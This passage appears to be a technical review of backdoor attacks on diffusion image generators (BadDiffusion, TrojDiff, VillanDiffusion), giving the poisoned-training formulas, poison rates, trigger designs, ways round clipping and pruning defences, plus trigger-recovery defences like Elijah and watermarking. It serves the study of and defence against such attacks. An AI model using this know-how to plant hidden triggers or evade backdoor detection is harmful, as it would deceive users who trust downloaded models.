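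The technical report *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), on a model that animates people to match a recording of speech, gives the details. Training uses independent Gaussian noise and a single noise level for the whole clip, but it concentrates on high levels. The program first draws a number u between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the midpoint of the distribution, and converts it to

t = 5u / (1 + 4u)

A u of 0.5 becomes a t of 0.83, so in half of all training examples the noise has at least five times the weight of the clean video. Stronger noise is another way to keep a network from recovering the picture just by averaging frames.

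PYoCo's main comparison used small models that worked directly on pixels, whereas Kandinsky and CogVideoX work on compressed video. It is therefore uncertain whether a large model that works on compressed video would benefit from PYoCo's noise, especially if it has trained on enough video to depend less on an earlier image model.

*FlowC2S* (2026) extends an existing video without starting from noise. Flow matching can connect any two distributions, so the model learns a path directly from the current frames to the ones that follow.

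## A trigger hidden in the training noise: BadDiffusion

A video model trained on correlated noise works properly only when it starts from correlated noise. An attacker can exploit a similar dependence by training one model on two kinds of noise. The model then generates ordinary pictures from ordinary noise, but generates the same picture, chosen by the attacker, whenever the noise has a certain pattern added.

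Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) demonstrated this attack and named it BadDiffusion in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a later study of defences, credits it as the first successful backdoor in an unconditional diffusion model, which generates pictures without a prompt. Truong and colleagues describe a similar attack, TrojDiff, as concurrent work.

*Backdoor Sentinel* also classes BadDiffusion as data poisoning, which is too narrow, because the attack changes the training program as well as the data.

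### The scenario

The attacker publishes a ready-made model, and a user downloads it. The user tests the model by generating some pictures from ordinary noise, looking at them and comparing their FID with the figure the attacker advertised. If the pictures are as good as promised, the user accepts the model.

The attacker can train a model from scratch or fine-tune a clean model that someone else has published. Fine-tuning is more worrying because it takes little compute and people routinely share fine-tuned models. Chou and colleagues give the example of Waifu Diffusion, which a third party made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, though they do not suggest that it contains a backdoor.

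### The altered formula

Most training images go through the usual process. For the rest, a share set by the poison rate, the training program replaces the image with the target y and mixes in a third ingredient, r:

x_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1−√ᾱ_t) r + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

This is RayFlow's shifted-mean formula, but here r contains the trigger. To make r, the program stamps a small pattern, such as a grey square, on a training photograph. The photograph varies between poisoned examples, but the pattern and the target stay the same. By the noisiest step, r has replaced the target, so the attacker can set off the backdoor later by adding the trigger pattern to the starting noise.

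The victim's software will run the standard generation procedure, so the attacker has to find a prediction that makes this procedure lead from r to y. Subtracting r from both sides of the formula gives

x_t − r = √ᾱ_t (y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε

This is ordinary diffusion, with y − r as the clean image and x_t − r as the noisy one. The standard update therefore works for x_t − r, and adding r back afterwards gives

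x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1−√α_t) r − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)) ε ] + σ_t z

The standard update has no separate term for r, so the network's prediction has to include it. The two updates agree if the network predicts

ε + d_t r, where d_t = √(1−ᾱ_t) · (1−√α_t)/(1−α_t) = √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)

The simplification uses the identity 1−α_t = (1−√α_t)(1+√α_t). For poisoned examples, the training target is ε + d_t r instead of ε. Because α_t is always close to 1, d_t is about half of √(1−ᾱ_t), so it rises from almost 0 at the cleanest step to about 0.5 at the noisiest.

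### One noisy value with two right answers

For example, at the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, a clean pixel with x_0 = 0 and noise of 0.4 has a noisy value of 0.866 × 0.4, or 0.346. A poisoned pixel with y = 1, r = −1 and the same noise has the same noisy value, because the target's contribution of 0.5 and the trigger's contribution of −0.5 cancel.

The right answer for the clean example is the noise itself, 0.40. For the poisoned one, d_t is about 0.43 at this step, so the right answer is 0.40 − 0.43, or about −0.03. If a tenth of the training examples were like the poisoned one and the rest like the clean one, the best prediction from this pixel alone would be the weighted average, about 0.36, which is wrong for both.

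A real network takes the whole image as input, so it can use the pattern across pixels to determine which answer applies. At this step, a poisoned input looks like a double exposure, with the target and the stamped photograph each at half strength under the noise, and clean photographs rarely look like this.

At the start of generation, the target is not yet visible, so the network can rely only on the trigger. The trigger is detectable because it covers many pixels. One trigger that Chou and colleagues used on CIFAR10 measures 14 × 14 pixels, which is 588 of the image's 3,072 colour values. Averaging 588 independent noise values cuts the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.04, so a pattern that shifts each value by only 0.25 moves the average by about six standard deviations.

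Even though this pattern is faint, ordinary noise matches it as strongly as noise containing the trigger does less than once in a billion draws, so the two kinds of input almost never overlap.

### Results on small photographs

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean public CIFAR10 model with two triggers, a grey square and a small stop sign, and five targets. They did not report an attack success rate. Instead, they measured the mean squared error between triggered outputs and the target, averaged over three runs. With a picture of a hat as the target, the results were:

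| Poison rate | FID, grey square | Error, grey square | FID, stop sign | Error, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 8.32 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.007 | 7.57 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 8.17 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 7.77 | 0.00001 |

The FID columns describe pictures from ordinary noise, and the error columns describe pictures from triggered noise.

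Chou and colleagues conclude that a poison rate of 5 per cent is enough in most cases, but their fine-tuned models only partly succeeded at that rate. Across the ten combinations of trigger and target, the error in reproducing the target was 30 to 68 per cent of the original model's. SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures, averaged between 0.27 and 0.65. The models may have produced the target only some of the time, but the averages can't confirm this. At 10 per cent, the error was below 0.01 in every combination, and at 20 per cent the match was nearly perfect.

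Training from scratch made the backdoor more reliable. With the grey square and the hat, a poison rate of 5 per cent reduced the error to 0.000003, but the FID was 18.01, compared with 8.53 for the fine-tuned model. Chou and colleagues consider fine-tuning better for an attacker because it takes much less training and produces better images. They give no FID for a clean model trained from scratch in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the difference the backdoor caused.

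The size of the grey square also mattered. In a separate test with the hat as the target, an 18 × 18 square gave an error of 0.013, while a 4 × 4 square gave 0.233, hardly better than the original model. This matches the averaging argument, because a smaller square gives the network fewer pixels to average. With the stop sign as the trigger, the error showed no clear trend with size.

### Faces, and an independent test

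Chou and colleagues also fine-tuned a model of celebrity faces on CelebA-HQ at 256 × 256 pixels. The trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a picture of a cat. A poison rate of 20 per cent cut the error from 0.385 to 0.003, and the FID improved from 8.43 to 7.43. With the grey square and the hat, the same rate left an error of 0.066, and it took 30 per cent to reach 0.001. Each result comes from a single run.

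*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the attack in a comparison of nine backdoor methods. On CIFAR10, with the grey square as the trigger and a cartoon cat as the target, the error was 0.02 at a poison rate of 10 per cent and 0.00003 at 30 per cent. The attack at 10 per cent took about 67 minutes.

Lin and colleagues' attempt on celebrity faces failed. Even at a poison rate of 50 per cent, the error was 0.26 and the FID of ordinary pictures was 57.43. They trained for only half as long as the original researchers and suggest that more training might have helped. The attack clearly works on small photographs, but its success on larger ones depends on how the attacker trains the model.

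Later attackers need to alter fewer examples. *TooBad* (2026) describes a backdoor with an "ultra-low" poison rate and an imperceptible trigger.

### Why a quality test misses the backdoor

In the CIFAR10 table, every backdoored model had a better FID score than the clean model it came from, so a user who compared the two would probably choose the one with the backdoor.

When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on clean images only, its FID also improved, so the improvement likely came from the extra training rather than the backdoor. An attacker can use this improvement to hide any small loss of quality that the backdoor causes.

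Image quality fell for some combinations of trigger and target at high poison rates. When the trigger was the grey square and the target was a simple pattern in one corner, the FID rose to 20.10 at a poison rate of 50 per cent and 55.42 at 90 per cent. With the stop sign as the trigger, it stayed below 9 for all five targets, even at 90 per cent. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers make training more likely to collapse. An attacker has little reason to use such high poison rates, since 20 per cent was enough for the attack to work with every combination on CIFAR10.

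Generating many more pictures than the 10,000 used to compute each of these FID scores would not reveal the backdoor either. The user would have to know the trigger or search for it.

### Who can supply the trigger

Outsiders can supply the trigger when a diffusion model takes a picture as input, so the objection by Aiken and colleagues that outsiders cannot reach the starting noise does not apply there. Chou and colleagues tested whether a backdoored CIFAR10 model could repair pictures with added noise, missing lines or missing blocks. The model repaired pictures without the trigger, but produced the target when a picture contained it. Any customer of a website that used such a model to repair uploaded pictures could therefore activate the backdoor.

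### Faster samplers break the original attack

The correction d_t fits the original generation procedure, which adds fresh noise at every step. Many users prefer DDIM or another faster method that omits this noise. Repeating the derivation for DDIM with small steps gives a correction of about √(1−ᾱ_t), twice d_t. In the one-pixel example, DDIM would need a prediction of about −0.47, but the backdoored network gives −0.03.

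The mismatch nearly disabled the backdoor. One of Chou and colleagues' tests used the stop sign as both trigger and target, with a 10 per cent poison rate. The error rose from 0.009 with the original procedure to 0.128 with DDIM, close to the clean model's 0.148. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness, with the error rising from 0.02 to 0.36.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, traced the failure to this factor of two and showed how an attacker can choose the correction to suit the sampler. With that change, a poison rate of about 10 per cent was enough for the attack to succeed with all the faster samplers they tried on CIFAR10. Fast samplers had therefore protected users from the original attack only by accident. Defenders should test a suspect model with more than one sampler, because a backdoor built for one may barely work with another.

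### Searching the weights for the target

Chou and colleagues tried to expose their own backdoor with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a defence for image classifiers. It relies on the idea that small, well-chosen changes to a backdoored classifier's weights make it assign every image to the attacker's class. The defender can then find and remove the neurons responsible. To adapt it to diffusion models, they looked for weight changes that would make the model produce its hidden target.

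The search was unstable. For a model with a 5 per cent poison rate, the recovered picture at first came closer to the target, with its error falling from 0.062 to 0.030 over three rounds. By the fifth round, the error had jumped to 0.106 and the picture had turned black. Doubling one setting of the search made the error rise from the start.

The researchers could tell which round was best only because they had chosen the target themselves. A real defender wouldn't know the target, so they would have no obvious way to tell when to stop.

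Pruning might still work with a better way to find the neurons to remove. Lin and colleagues compared a BadDiffusion model's responses to triggered and ordinary noise. Some neurons responded much more strongly to the trigger at the start of generation, but the difference faded later. This suggests that a small group of neurons may be responsible for the backdoor.

### An accidental defence: clipping

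Chou and colleagues found a more effective defence by accident. At every generation step, the network's prediction ε̂ implies an estimate of the finished picture:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) ε̂)/√ᾱ_t

Clipping limits this estimate to the normal pixel range, from −1 to 1, and generation continues from the clipped estimate.

At a poison rate of 20 per cent, with the grey square as the trigger, the results were:

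| Target | Error without clipping | Error with clipping | FID without clipping | FID with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0.00001 | 0.109 | 8.89 | 8.90 |
| Corner pattern | 0.0001 | 0.050 | 12.86 | 12.99 |

Clipping left ordinary pictures almost unchanged and greatly weakened the backdoor, but did not remove it completely. The average SSIM was still about 0.3 for both targets, compared with almost 0 for the original model, so some trace of the target apparently remained.

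Chou and colleagues suspected that clipping weakens the trigger and sends generation back towards its normal course, but they left the detailed mechanism to future work. The formulas above support their explanation. An ideal clean model's estimate is an average of training images, which always lies between −1 and 1, so clipping does not affect it. With triggered noise, the ideal backdoored prediction ε + d_t r gives an estimate of about

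x̂_0 ≈ y + r · (1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)

In the one-pixel example, this is 0.75, which is within the range. But at the noisiest step r is multiplied by about 77, so the estimate for the same pixel is about −76, which clipping changes to −1.

The backdoor depends on these extreme values. Near the start of generation, each update shrinks everything in the noisy picture by about 1 per cent, including the trigger, and the extreme estimate restores what was lost. Clipping the estimate prevents it from doing so. After 100 steps, the trigger would be down to about 38 per cent of its original strength, compared with 98 per cent in the poisoned training examples at that step, so the network's input would look more like ordinary noise.

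The formula in the conference version of the paper (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) clips the noisy image instead of the estimate. This should do far more damage, because nearly a third of standard Gaussian values lie outside the range from −1 to 1. The unchanged FID scores are more consistent with clipping the estimate.

### Why clipping did not last

Chou and colleagues warned that clipping would probably fail against more advanced attacks, or attackers who adapted to it. Their *VillanDiffusion* experiments confirmed this six months later. With most of the faster samplers, the backdoor survived clipping and the quality of ordinary pictures fell sharply.

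According to Chou and colleagues, the clipping in these experiments applied to the noisy picture, which may explain the loss of quality. Clipping the estimate would probably not have stopped the backdoor either. These samplers need a larger correction, which makes the estimate for triggered noise about y − (1−√ᾱ_t) r. This is never more than 1 outside the normal range, so clipping would remove little.

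*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) optimized the trigger to be hard to see. Clipping and Adversarial Neuron Pruning were completely ineffective against this attack. Fine-tuning the model on clean images did not remove the backdoor, and neither did *Elijah* (2023), the first method designed to detect and remove backdoors in diffusion models.

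## Triggers that lead to a whole class of images: TrojDiff

The target in BadDiffusion is one fixed picture. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) plants triggers that lead to a whole class of pictures, so triggered noise can produce a different horse each time. It changes the spread of the noise as well as its mean, and moves the correction for the trigger from the network to the generation procedure. Moving the correction simplifies training but makes the attack much harder to use against a real victim.

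### A shifted mean and a smaller spread

For triggered examples, Chen and colleagues keep the usual mixing formula and replace the noise ε with μ + γε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) (μ + γε), where μ = (1−γ) δ

Here δ is the trigger, an image with values from −1 to 1, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness remains. In the main experiments, δ is a picture of Hello Kitty and γ is 0.6. The starting noise then has a mean of 0.4 times the picture and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it looks like a faint Hello Kitty under weakened static.

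TrojDiff also tests a small white square in the bottom right corner as a trigger. Here γ is 0.1 inside the square, which makes the square almost solid white, and 1 everywhere else, which leaves ordinary noise.

In TrojDiff, the network only has to estimate ε, with or without the trigger, whereas in BadDiffusion it also has to predict a share of the trigger. TrojDiff removes the trigger through a modified generation procedure.

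For example, take the pixel from the earlier sections, with x_0 = 0.8, ε = −0.5 and ᾱ_t = 0.25, and suppose the trigger is white at that point (δ = 1). With γ = 0.6, the noise becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, and the mixture is 0.4 + 0.866 × 0.1, or about 0.487. The right prediction is still −0.5. To get from there to the clean pixel, the program has to undo both the shift and the shrinkage:

x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) (μ + γε̂)] / √ᾱ_t

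This gives 0.8, as it should. The standard formula has no μ or γ and gives 1.84, far outside the normal pixel range.

### Horses, handwritten eights and Mickey Mouse

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target on CIFAR10 and on CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels:

- a class from the training data: horses for CIFAR10, and smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth for CelebA
- a class from outside it: handwritten eights from MNIST
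- a single image: a picture of Mickey Mouse.

The attack with horses adds no pictures to the dataset. The training program uses each horse picture twice, once with ordinary noise and once with triggered noise. Horses make up a tenth of CIFAR10, so the program trains on about one triggered example for every ten ordinary ones. Someone who inspected the dataset would find 50,000 unaltered photographs with correct labels.

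The researchers fine-tuned public models, generated 10,000 triggered pictures for each test, and used a classifier to count how many belonged to the target class. Classifiers make mistakes, so they also ran the classifier on real test pictures of that class. With the original generation method, the attack success rates were:

| Data and target class | Hello Kitty trigger | White square trigger | Real test pictures |
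|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, horses | 90.1% | 79.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR10, handwritten eights | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| CelebA, chosen type of face | 96.9% | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, handwritten eights | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The results with DDIM were similar, ranging from 81.5 to 99.4 per cent. The original method reproduced the Mickey Mouse target almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00001 on CIFAR10 and at most 0.0003 on CelebA.

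The generated faces passed the classifier more often than real ones did. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the generated faces are closer to the training pictures than the test pictures are. That is plausible, since the classifier learned from those same training pictures, but the higher pass rate does not mean that the generated faces are better.

A more serious gap is that none of these measures tests variety, so a model that produced one convincing horse 10,000 times would score 100 per cent. Variety is the main thing TrojDiff adds to BadDiffusion, but the evidence for it is a set of sample pictures.

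The backdoors barely affected the quality of ordinary images. On CIFAR10, a model fine-tuned on clean data had an FID of 4.60. Averaged over the two triggers, the backdoored models had FIDs of 4.61 when the target was Mickey Mouse, 4.72 when it was horses and 4.80 when it was eights, a rise of at most 0.20. With DDIM, the largest average rise was 0.57. On CelebA, the backdoored models had slightly better average scores than the clean one with the original method.

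These comparisons use a fine-tuned model as the baseline. The public CIFAR10 model that Chen and colleagues started from scored 3.18, so a user who knew that figure would notice a decline, though fine-tuning on clean data caused most of it. They found that training from scratch with their code reached only 5.23, and that fine-tuning moved the better public model's score towards that level.

### How much randomness to leave

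The choice of γ is a compromise. Chen and colleagues varied it for the horse target with the Hello Kitty trigger and found the highest success rate at 0.6.

At γ = 0.9, the trigger was so faint that the model sometimes produced something other than a horse. The success rate fell to 83.4 per cent with the original method and 79.1 per cent with DDIM. The researchers attribute this to triggered and clean noise overlapping too much for the network to tell them apart.

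The two kinds of noise overlap very little. A CIFAR10-sized array of ordinary noise has a root-mean-square value of about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. With γ = 0.9, the trigger noise has a value of at most about 0.91, roughly seven standard deviations lower. An ideal network could separate the two almost perfectly, so the difficulty is more likely that a real network is slow to learn such a faint cue. With γ = 0.6, the value is at most about 0.72, a difference that a simple test on the noise would also detect.

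At γ = 0.3, the starting noise is mostly trigger, which leaves the network little randomness to turn into different horses. Some pictures still contained traces of Hello Kitty.

Setting γ to 0 instead of 0.1 removed all randomness inside the white square, and a grey patch appeared in the corner of the generated pictures. The share of triggered pictures that resembled real handwritten eights fell from 75.3 to 40.1 per cent on CIFAR10, and the error for Mickey Mouse rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024.

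Chen and colleagues conclude that every pixel needs some random space. The formula above suggests this is because the network has no influence on pixels where γ = 0, since the modified procedure multiplies its estimate by γ. If such a pixel starts at pure white, the formula takes it to about 0.003 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is mid-grey, whatever the target is.

The measured errors, 0.0024 on CIFAR10 and 0.0022 on CelebA, fit this explanation. A grey square a tenth of the picture's width and height would add about 0.0022 to the error if the target has a plain white or black corner and the error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

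### The attacker needs the generation code

TrojDiff works only if the triggered noise goes through the modified sampling procedure. Chou and colleagues point this out in *VillanDiffusion*, describing TrojDiff's attacker as having access to both training and the sampler.

The attack would probably fail with triggered noise and standard software. The standard formula incorrectly gives 1.84 for the example pixel, and its error is much larger near the start of generation because it divides by a √ᾱ_t of about 0.006. After a few steps, the noisy picture would no longer resemble anything from training. Chen and colleagues do not report testing this combination.

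In TrojDiff's scenario, the user runs the standard generation procedure and the attacker triggers the backdoor later, but the paper does not explain how the modified procedure would get onto the user's computer. An insider could put it there, or a publisher who also supplies the generation code could include it.

Someone with that much control has simpler options. The code could return a stored picture of Mickey Mouse, or load a second model that generates horses. The backdoor does hide the target images in the weights, but the code would still have to contain the trigger and an unusual formula, and a reviewer could find both. **TrojDiff is therefore better evidence of what a network can learn than of what an outside attacker can do.**

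The plain prediction target helps the attacker in one way, by letting a TrojDiff model work with both the original sampling method and DDIM, since each has its own modified procedure. BadDiffusion builds a correction for one sampler into the network and nearly stops working with another. Changing the amount of fresh noise added in DDIM made little difference to TrojDiff's success rate, which averaged about 87 per cent for horses.

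### One formula for both attacks

*VillanDiffusion* treats these attacks as cases of a more general formula, which later work writes as

x_t = a(t) x_0 + b(t) ε + c(t) r

The three coefficients set how much of the image, the noise and the trigger pattern r is present at each step. In a backdoored example, x_0 is the target.

| Training example | a(t) | b(t) | c(t) | Starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
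| Ordinary | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 0 | ε |
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t | r + ε |
| TrojDiff, with r = μ | √ᾱ_t | γ√(1−ᾱ_t) | √(1−ᾱ_t) | μ + γε |

The trigger lasts longer in TrojDiff than in BadDiffusion. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, when the picture is nearly clean, c(t) is still 0.32 in TrojDiff but has fallen to 0.05 in BadDiffusion.

Chou and colleagues use the same b(t) for clean and backdoored examples, so TrojDiff's weaker noise fits the formula only if b(t) can differ between them. The formula also covers only the noisy input, while the main practical difference between the two attacks is what the network should predict from that input.

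Chou and colleagues adapt that prediction to the victim's sampler instead of modifying the sampler. They tested seven fast samplers: DDIM, DEIS, DPM-Solver, DPM-Solver++, Heun's method, PNDM and UniPC. All are standard tools that people use with models they did not train.

They also extended the attack to latent diffusion models and to score-based models, which add increasing noise without scaling down the image, so a(t) is always 1. The attack worked on both, and on ordinary pixel models of small photographs and celebrity faces. On the faces, a poison rate of 20 per cent was enough, but the FID worsened by 25 to 85 per cent. They suggest longer training would reduce this decline in quality.

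For Stable Diffusion v1-4, the trigger was placed in the caption and the noise was left unchanged. The results partly resemble those of the γ experiments. When a trigger word barely changed the caption's numerical representation, the model produced the target about as often for clean captions as for triggered ones. The made-up word "mignneko" changed the representation more and worked well on two datasets. The word "anonymous" worked on captions of faces but not on captions of Pokémon.

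*VillanDiffusion* showed that more models and samplers are at risk. But the targets in all these experiments were single pictures, so it did not show that TrojDiff's class targets work without a modified sampler.

### How many examples an attacker must alter

*TooBad* includes a useful measurement of *VillanDiffusion* at different poison rates. The tests used CIFAR10, with a stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target, and averaged three runs:

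| Poison rate | Attack success rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.004 |
| 5% | 38% | 0.083 |
| 3% | 3% | – |
| 2% | 1% | – |
| 1% | 0% | – |

At the lowest rates, the triggered models produced black pictures with stray marks instead of the hat.

The success rate of 38 per cent suggests that a half-successful model makes good copies of the target some of the time, rather than poor copies every time. The same is probably true of BadDiffusion, whose errors with the same trigger and target were almost identical. The two methods should agree, because the tests used a sampler that adds fresh noise, and for such samplers *VillanDiffusion* reduces to BadDiffusion.

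An ideal network would learn the backdoor at any poison rate, since triggered and clean inputs hardly overlap. The sharp fall in success rate is therefore a limit of real training, and the poison rate at which it occurs varies with the model and dataset. For a latent model trained on celebrity faces, the success rate fell from 76 per cent at a poison rate of 10 per cent to 32 per cent at 5 per cent. For a score-based model trained on CIFAR10, it fell from 70 per cent at a poison rate of 50 per cent to zero at 45 per cent.

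A defender shouldn't treat any of these poison rates as a safety margin, because an attacker who can alter the training noise can usually choose the rate too.

### Hidden pictures as proof of ownership

The need for a special generation procedure matters less when the person who knows the trigger also runs the test. For example, a company can train its model to produce a particular picture in response to a secret pattern, and later check whether a suspected stolen copy does the same.

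Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, built such a mark from noise much like TrojDiff's. During training, the program adds ordinary noise to the hidden picture and then mixes in a secret pattern b:

x̃_t = γ x_t + (1−γ) b

At the noisiest step this is γε + (1−γ) b, which has the same form as TrojDiff's triggered noise. The network again learns to predict plain ε, but the secret pattern stays at the same strength at every step, so c(t) in the general formula is constant.

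To check a suspect model, the owner starts from ordinary noise and mixes in b each time the network makes a prediction. This requires the owner or a trusted third party to have full access to the model. It also means the mark never appears in the model's normal output.

When the hidden picture was a drawing of an apple, the similarity between the recovered picture and the original averaged 0.998 on CIFAR10, where 1 is a perfect match. An unmarked model scored 0.029. The mark raised the FID of ordinary pictures from 5.49 to 5.74 on average. The hidden target could also be a whole class of images. With handwritten fives as the target, the FID rose to 6.10.

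The mark survived conversion of the weights to lower precision, and it survived random changes to them up to the point where the model itself became useless. Further training was more effective at removing it. Fine-tuning on a fifth as much data as the owner used to embed the mark was enough to defeat the standard test.

Peng and colleagues also tried a more lenient test, which averages only the recovered pictures with a similarity above 0.8. With this test, the mark lasted until the thief had used half as much data. The average is always above 0.8 if any picture qualifies, so it is a poor measure of how strong the mark still is. But even a few close matches would be good evidence of theft, since an unmarked model is very unlikely to produce one.

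*Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025) extends the approach to Stable Diffusion, with a QR code as the hidden picture. Other watermarks for text-to-image models put the trigger in the prompt. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two of these, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark, rely on trigger words that look out of place, so an automated check can flag them.

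Random changes to the weights had to reach a size of 0.009 before they noticeably weakened SleeperMark, but changes chosen to do as much damage as possible needed to reach only 0.0003. Peng and colleagues tested their mark only against random changes, so it may be more fragile than their results suggest. Qi and colleagues propose a mark without a trigger, and prove that under certain conditions the owner can still verify it after any change to the weights below a set size.

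### A model that needs a signature

An ownership mark helps only after a model has been stolen. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles of triggered and ordinary inputs in *GoodDiffusion* to stop a thief from using the model. Their model works properly only when the input carries a secret signature, and otherwise produces a picture with a warning.

They tested this on diffusion bridge models, which turn one image into another, such as a blurred photograph into a sharp one. The signature goes into the input photograph, not the noise. A separate network on the owner's server computes a different signature for each photograph, so an authorized user has to request one every time.

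Without signatures, at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on CelebA produced a usable picture, and none did on ImageNet. The models wrongly refused at most 0.31 per cent of authorized requests. Image quality fell for legitimate users, by amounts that varied widely. For enlarging small CelebA photographs, the FID rose from 12.68 to 16.22 with one model and from 13.42 to 28.64 with another.

A preliminary test on Stable Diffusion used a secret phrase in the prompt as the signature. Between 3.3 and 4.5 per cent of unauthorized attempts succeeded, and the FID for authorized users hardly changed.

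The protection does not survive fine-tuning. After 50 training steps on ordinary image pairs, every unauthorized attempt counted as a success, although the pictures were still poor. Qin and colleagues argue that a thief with the means to do this could instead train a new model, which would be better. Their results only partly support this. After 200 steps, the stolen model had a better FID than the new one (22.50 against 25.19) but scored slightly worse on two measures of how closely the pictures matched the originals.

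The argument also depends on new models taking little compute to train. In this test, a model trained from scratch had an FID of 22.44 after only 50 steps, so there was little reason to steal one. A thief would have much more to gain from fine-tuning a stolen copy of a model that cost millions to train.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether a thief could work out the signature from the weights. They first gave every photograph the same signature, a patch of noise in one corner. The thief knew that the signature was a fixed pattern added to the input, and searched for one that made the model behave normally on 10,000 example pairs. The recovered pattern closely resembled the real one and made the model work normally in 98.5 per cent of attempts to enlarge photographs, 69.2 per cent of attempts to fill in missing parts and almost 100 per cent of attempts to remove blur.

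When each photograph had its own signature, the same search found no pattern that worked for all of them, and at most 0.04 per cent of attempts succeeded. The thief's search is a form of trigger recovery, which defenders use to look for backdoors in a suspect model.

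## Recovering and removing a hidden trigger: Elijah

Unlike the thief in the GoodDiffusion test, someone checking a downloaded model for a backdoor does not know which pictures to look for, because the target could be anything. *Elijah* is a defence by An, Chou and colleagues, including the three researchers who created BadDiffusion. It recovers a likely trigger from the model's first prediction, checks what pictures that trigger produces, and retrains the model to ignore it. It worked almost perfectly in the team's own tests, but much less well in some later ones.

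### No labels to flip

Defences for image classifiers usually search for a trigger one label at a time. Neural Cleanse, for example, would test a classifier of cats and dogs by looking for the smallest pattern that makes it label dog pictures "cat", and then the smallest that makes it label cat pictures "dog". If one pattern is far smaller than the other, it is probably a trigger. A classifier with ten labels needs only ten searches.

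A diffusion model turns noise into a picture rather than a label, so a defender can't try every possible target. Even a CIFAR10-sized picture has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each. A defender who knew the target could find the trigger fairly simply, by adjusting a pattern until the model produced that picture. Elijah instead looks for a trace that the trigger leaves in the network's predictions, whatever the target is.

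### Half the trigger in the first prediction

BadDiffusion trains the network to predict ε + d_t r on triggered inputs, where r is the trigger. Averaging the predictions over many draws of noise cancels ε and leaves a fixed multiple of the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern τ that makes this loss as small as possible:

Loss(τ) = ‖ E[ M(ε + τ, T) ] − λτ ‖

Here M is the network, T is the noisiest step, E is the average over draws of standard Gaussian noise, and λ is the expected multiple. The search uses only the first generation step because the defender knows what the input looks like there. To use a later step, the program would have to run part of the generation process every time it adjusted the pattern.

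An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 after trying values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on some of their models. The BadDiffusion formula gives almost the same number. At the last step of the linear schedule, α_T is 0.98 and ᾱ_T is practically zero, so

d_T = √(1−ᾱ_T)/(1+√α_T) ≈ 1/(1+√0.98) ≈ 0.50

(Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, give the limit as 1, which would require α_T to be zero.)

For example, suppose the trigger is −1 at some pixel and the noise is 0.4, so the network receives −0.6. A BadDiffusion model should predict 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and its average prediction over many noise draws is −0.5, half the trigger. An ideal clean network would predict almost exactly −0.6, because its input at this step is normally nearly all noise. Its average prediction is therefore about −1, the whole trigger.

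The formulas for the other attacks give different multiples:

| Network | Average first prediction when the noise contains r |
|---|---|
| Ideal clean network | About r |
| BadDiffusion | About 0.5 r |
| TrojDiff | About 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, adapted to faster samplers | About r |

The last row suggests a weakness. VillanDiffusion doubles the correction for faster samplers, so its first prediction should nearly match a clean network's.

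Another weakness of the loss is that a pattern of all zeros satisfies the equation for any model, because the average prediction on ordinary noise is zero. Elijah starts from random values between 0 and 1 and makes a limited number of updates, so the result may depend on where the search starts and stops.

### Why the method still caught TrojDiff

With λ = 0.5, TrojDiff's real trigger does not satisfy the equation, yet An and colleagues reported detecting TrojDiff models with 98 per cent accuracy. Their method does not need the exact trigger. They found the recovered patterns usually differed from the real ones but could still set off the backdoor.

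A weakened trigger might also satisfy the equation. A TrojDiff network should include the whole pattern in its prediction when the trigger is extremely faint, as a clean network would, and none of the pattern when the trigger is at full strength. At some strength in between, the prediction would contain about half the pattern, which is what the search looks for. This explanation is plausible, but it does not guarantee that the search will find such a pattern.

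### Judging the pictures

Elijah next adds the recovered pattern to 16 draws of noise and generates a picture from each. It measures the average distance between pairs of pictures, which is close to zero if they are all the same. It also measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, which is low for smooth pictures. A clean model usually produces poor, noisy pictures when given an unfamiliar pattern, so low values on both measures suggest a backdoor.

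The defender still has to decide how low a measurement must be to count as suspicious. If backdoored models from another attack are available, Elijah trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to separate them from clean models. If only clean models are available, it sets a threshold for each measure that would wrongly flag 5 per cent of them. The thresholds were 92 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the attack and the measure.

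The distance test works best when the target is a single picture. If a trigger produces one of three pictures with equal probability, two outputs match only a third of the time, so the average distance is two thirds of the distance between different targets. If the target is a whole class, such as horses, the outputs may hardly ever match.

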